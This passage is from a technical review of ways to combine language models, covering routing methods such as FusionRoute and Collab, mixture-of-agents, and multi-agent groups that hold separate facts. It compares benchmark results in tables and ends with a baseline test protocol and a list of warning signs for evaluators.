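| Merged parameters (TaskArithmetic) | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.268 |
| One tuned model | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.394 |
| FusionRoute | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.426 |
| Best expert on each benchmark | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.446 |

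(The paper prints an average of 0.466 for choosing among whole Llama responses, but the five scores in that row average 0.446.)

FusionRoute has the highest average of the methods tested, but it doesn't beat sending each benchmark to its best expert. It closes 77% of the gap between the best single expert and that allocation with Llama 3, and 58% with Gemma 2. It beats the best expert for a benchmark in one of ten cases, ties in two and falls short in seven, although Xiong and colleagues write that it matches or exceeds the experts on their strongest benchmarks. The differences are small, and with 164 to 500 questions per benchmark, a difference of less than about 0.03 between two averages could be due to chance.

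These scores suggest that the router is good at choosing the expert a question needs. They barely test whether it can combine the experts' knowledge within an answer, because a maths benchmark rarely needs the coding expert. Choosing the right expert also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In one sample, FusionRoute leaves most of the coding to the coding expert, and the program is still wrong. The program should find the path through a grid with the lowest total, but it calculates the total for each cell on the top and left edges as if the path started there.

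The comparison may be unfair to *Collab*, whose results depend on its reward model. Xiong and colleagues used reward models that don't run code or check arithmetic. For Llama 3, they used a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral, following the original *Collab* experiments. For Gemma 2, they used a 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma.

A reward model, presumably the same one, also did poorly when choosing among the three experts' whole responses. With Llama 3, its picks averaged 0.446, while random picks would average 0.456. On MBPP, its picks scored 0.21, below the worst expert, so it must have tended to score wrong programs above correct ones. Some of *Collab*'s weakness may therefore come from the reward model rather than from switching.

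### Combining whole responses

If models share complete answers, each can draw on the others' knowledge. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges models in layers. Models in the first layer answer the question, and models in each later layer read all the answers from the previous layer and write better ones. Using only open models, this method scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

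It is less clear that the gain came from using different models. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the six models with six samples from the best one. This method, Self-MoA, scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% for the mixed pool and 53.1% for the best model alone.

The next test used three specialist models, for general knowledge, code and maths. In both merged columns below, the general-knowledge model reads six answers and writes the final one.

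| Task | Best specialist, one answer | Best of 13 mixed pools | Six answers from the best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| Code reasoning (CRUX) | 49.5 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.4 |

On code and maths, every mixed pool did worse than a single answer from the right specialist. The merging model was part of the cause. On maths, it lowered the score even when all six answers came from the maths specialist, and using that specialist as the merging model raised the score to 69.8.

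Mixed pools should have an advantage when the program doesn't know which task a question belongs to. Averaged over the three tasks, the best mixed pool scored 60.0, while six answers from the coding model, the best single model overall, scored 59.7. Sending each question to the right specialist for a single answer would score 61.7. A developer who can identify the type of question may therefore get better results from one specialist per question, with much less computation.

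Li and colleagues found that the final score rose with both the quality and the variety of the answers being merged, but quality mattered more. After they merged 30 answers from one model, adding a second model of similar ability raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding one that was 5% worse lowered it by more than 1.5%.

### Groups whose members hold separate facts

Even when models can talk to each other, they often don't mention what only they know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions. In one, four copies of a model have to choose where to evacuate a town. The facts all four have make the right destination look like a poor choice. Each copy also has one fact of its own, for example that a dam upstream is about to release water, and together these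 facts show which destination is safe.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion. Single models with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. That gap is partly built in, because the researchers kept most of the tasks only if GPT-4.1 could solve them with all the facts and not without. But their follow-up tests on 18 tasks show where the problem lies:

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
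|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Each copy shares a fact or two and an objection to the leading option, then the group decides | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each copy states everything it has at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The models could use the facts once someone had stated them. The same applies when combining models at decoding time, where the models share only the answer. An instruction to set out the relevant facts before the conclusion lets each model contribute what it knows. *Consilience* (2026) treats existing methods for this problem as only partial solutions.

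Groups of larger models have similar trouble using their best-informed member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) formed teams of four from models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The teams discussed each question for four rounds and then voted.

| % correct | MMLU Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
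| Best single model | 86.5 | 78 | 52 | 29 | 73.5 |
| Team | 86 | 76 | 51 | 28 | 63 |
| Team that knows which member to trust | 86 | 83 | 60 | 36 | 75 |
| At least one member right | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert, but that range compares the second row of the table with the last. Compared with the best single model, the teams lost at most 2 points on four benchmarks and 10.5 on MATH-500. With only 100 questions per benchmark, the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. Teams that were told whom to trust beat the best single model on four benchmarks, but the researchers could tell them only because they had the answers, which a builder won't have when the system is in use.

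Foroudian's November 2026 product notice, *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers*, describes a phone app that merges whole answers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models and accepts only information that the answers agree on. This should remove some invented facts, but also true ones that only one model can supply.

### A test protocol

A combination can beat a weak baseline without pooling any knowledge, so the choice of baselines matters most.

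| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| The best single model | The other models add something |
| The best model for each task | The combination does more than send questions to the right specialist |
| Choosing among whole responses at equal compute | The gain doesn't come only from extra computation |
| One model tuned on the same data | Combining is worth the trouble when a router needs training anyway |

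The builder should pick the best model, overall and for each task, on separate validation questions. Picking it on the test questions, as in the last row of the FusionRoute tables, slightly favours the baseline.

Equal compute means counting every model run, including rollouts and scoring. FusionRoute runs two models of similar size for each token, so its whole-response baseline should get about two responses from the best expert. The baseline for *Collab* with full rollouts would get thousands of responses.

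As in the earlier tests, the final score should come from a trusted judgement, not from the reward that steered the decoding. For the kettle answer, a chemist could check the facts, and twelve-year-olds could say what they understood.

Some of the test tasks should be unlike any used to train a router or set weights and thresholds. Shen and colleagues trained and tested Co-LLM on the same kinds of task, so their tests did not measure how it handles other kinds. The unfamiliar tasks should include the two-fact test and some that need two of the models at once, such as writing a program from a chemist's description.

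All the methods should answer the same questions. If the combination and a baseline get different results on a fifth of them, a 3-point difference needs about 850 questions to be statistically significant.

### Warning signs

- **A skill falls below every constituent.** With Gemma 2, *Collab* scored 0.45 on following instructions, while the worst expert scored 0.47. Coding suffered in the same way under equal-weight product mixing. An average over all tasks can hide this, so each skill needs its own score.
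- **The reward rises while accuracy falls.** This is reward over-optimisation, and plotting both as the steering gets stronger will reveal it.
- **Text breaks where the models switch.** Typical signs are stray characters, repeated phrases, unclosed brackets and notation that changes halfway through. Comparing the error rate in the 20 tokens after a switch with the rate elsewhere shows whether switching is the cause.
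- **The choice of model makes no difference.** If random switching in the same proportions does as well, the rule isn't finding the model that knows. If one model writes nearly everything, the others are mostly using up memory.
- **Specialist facts disappear.** The builder can list the correct facts that each specialist gives alone and count how many survive in the combined answer. A low count means that the other models are outvoting the one that knows.
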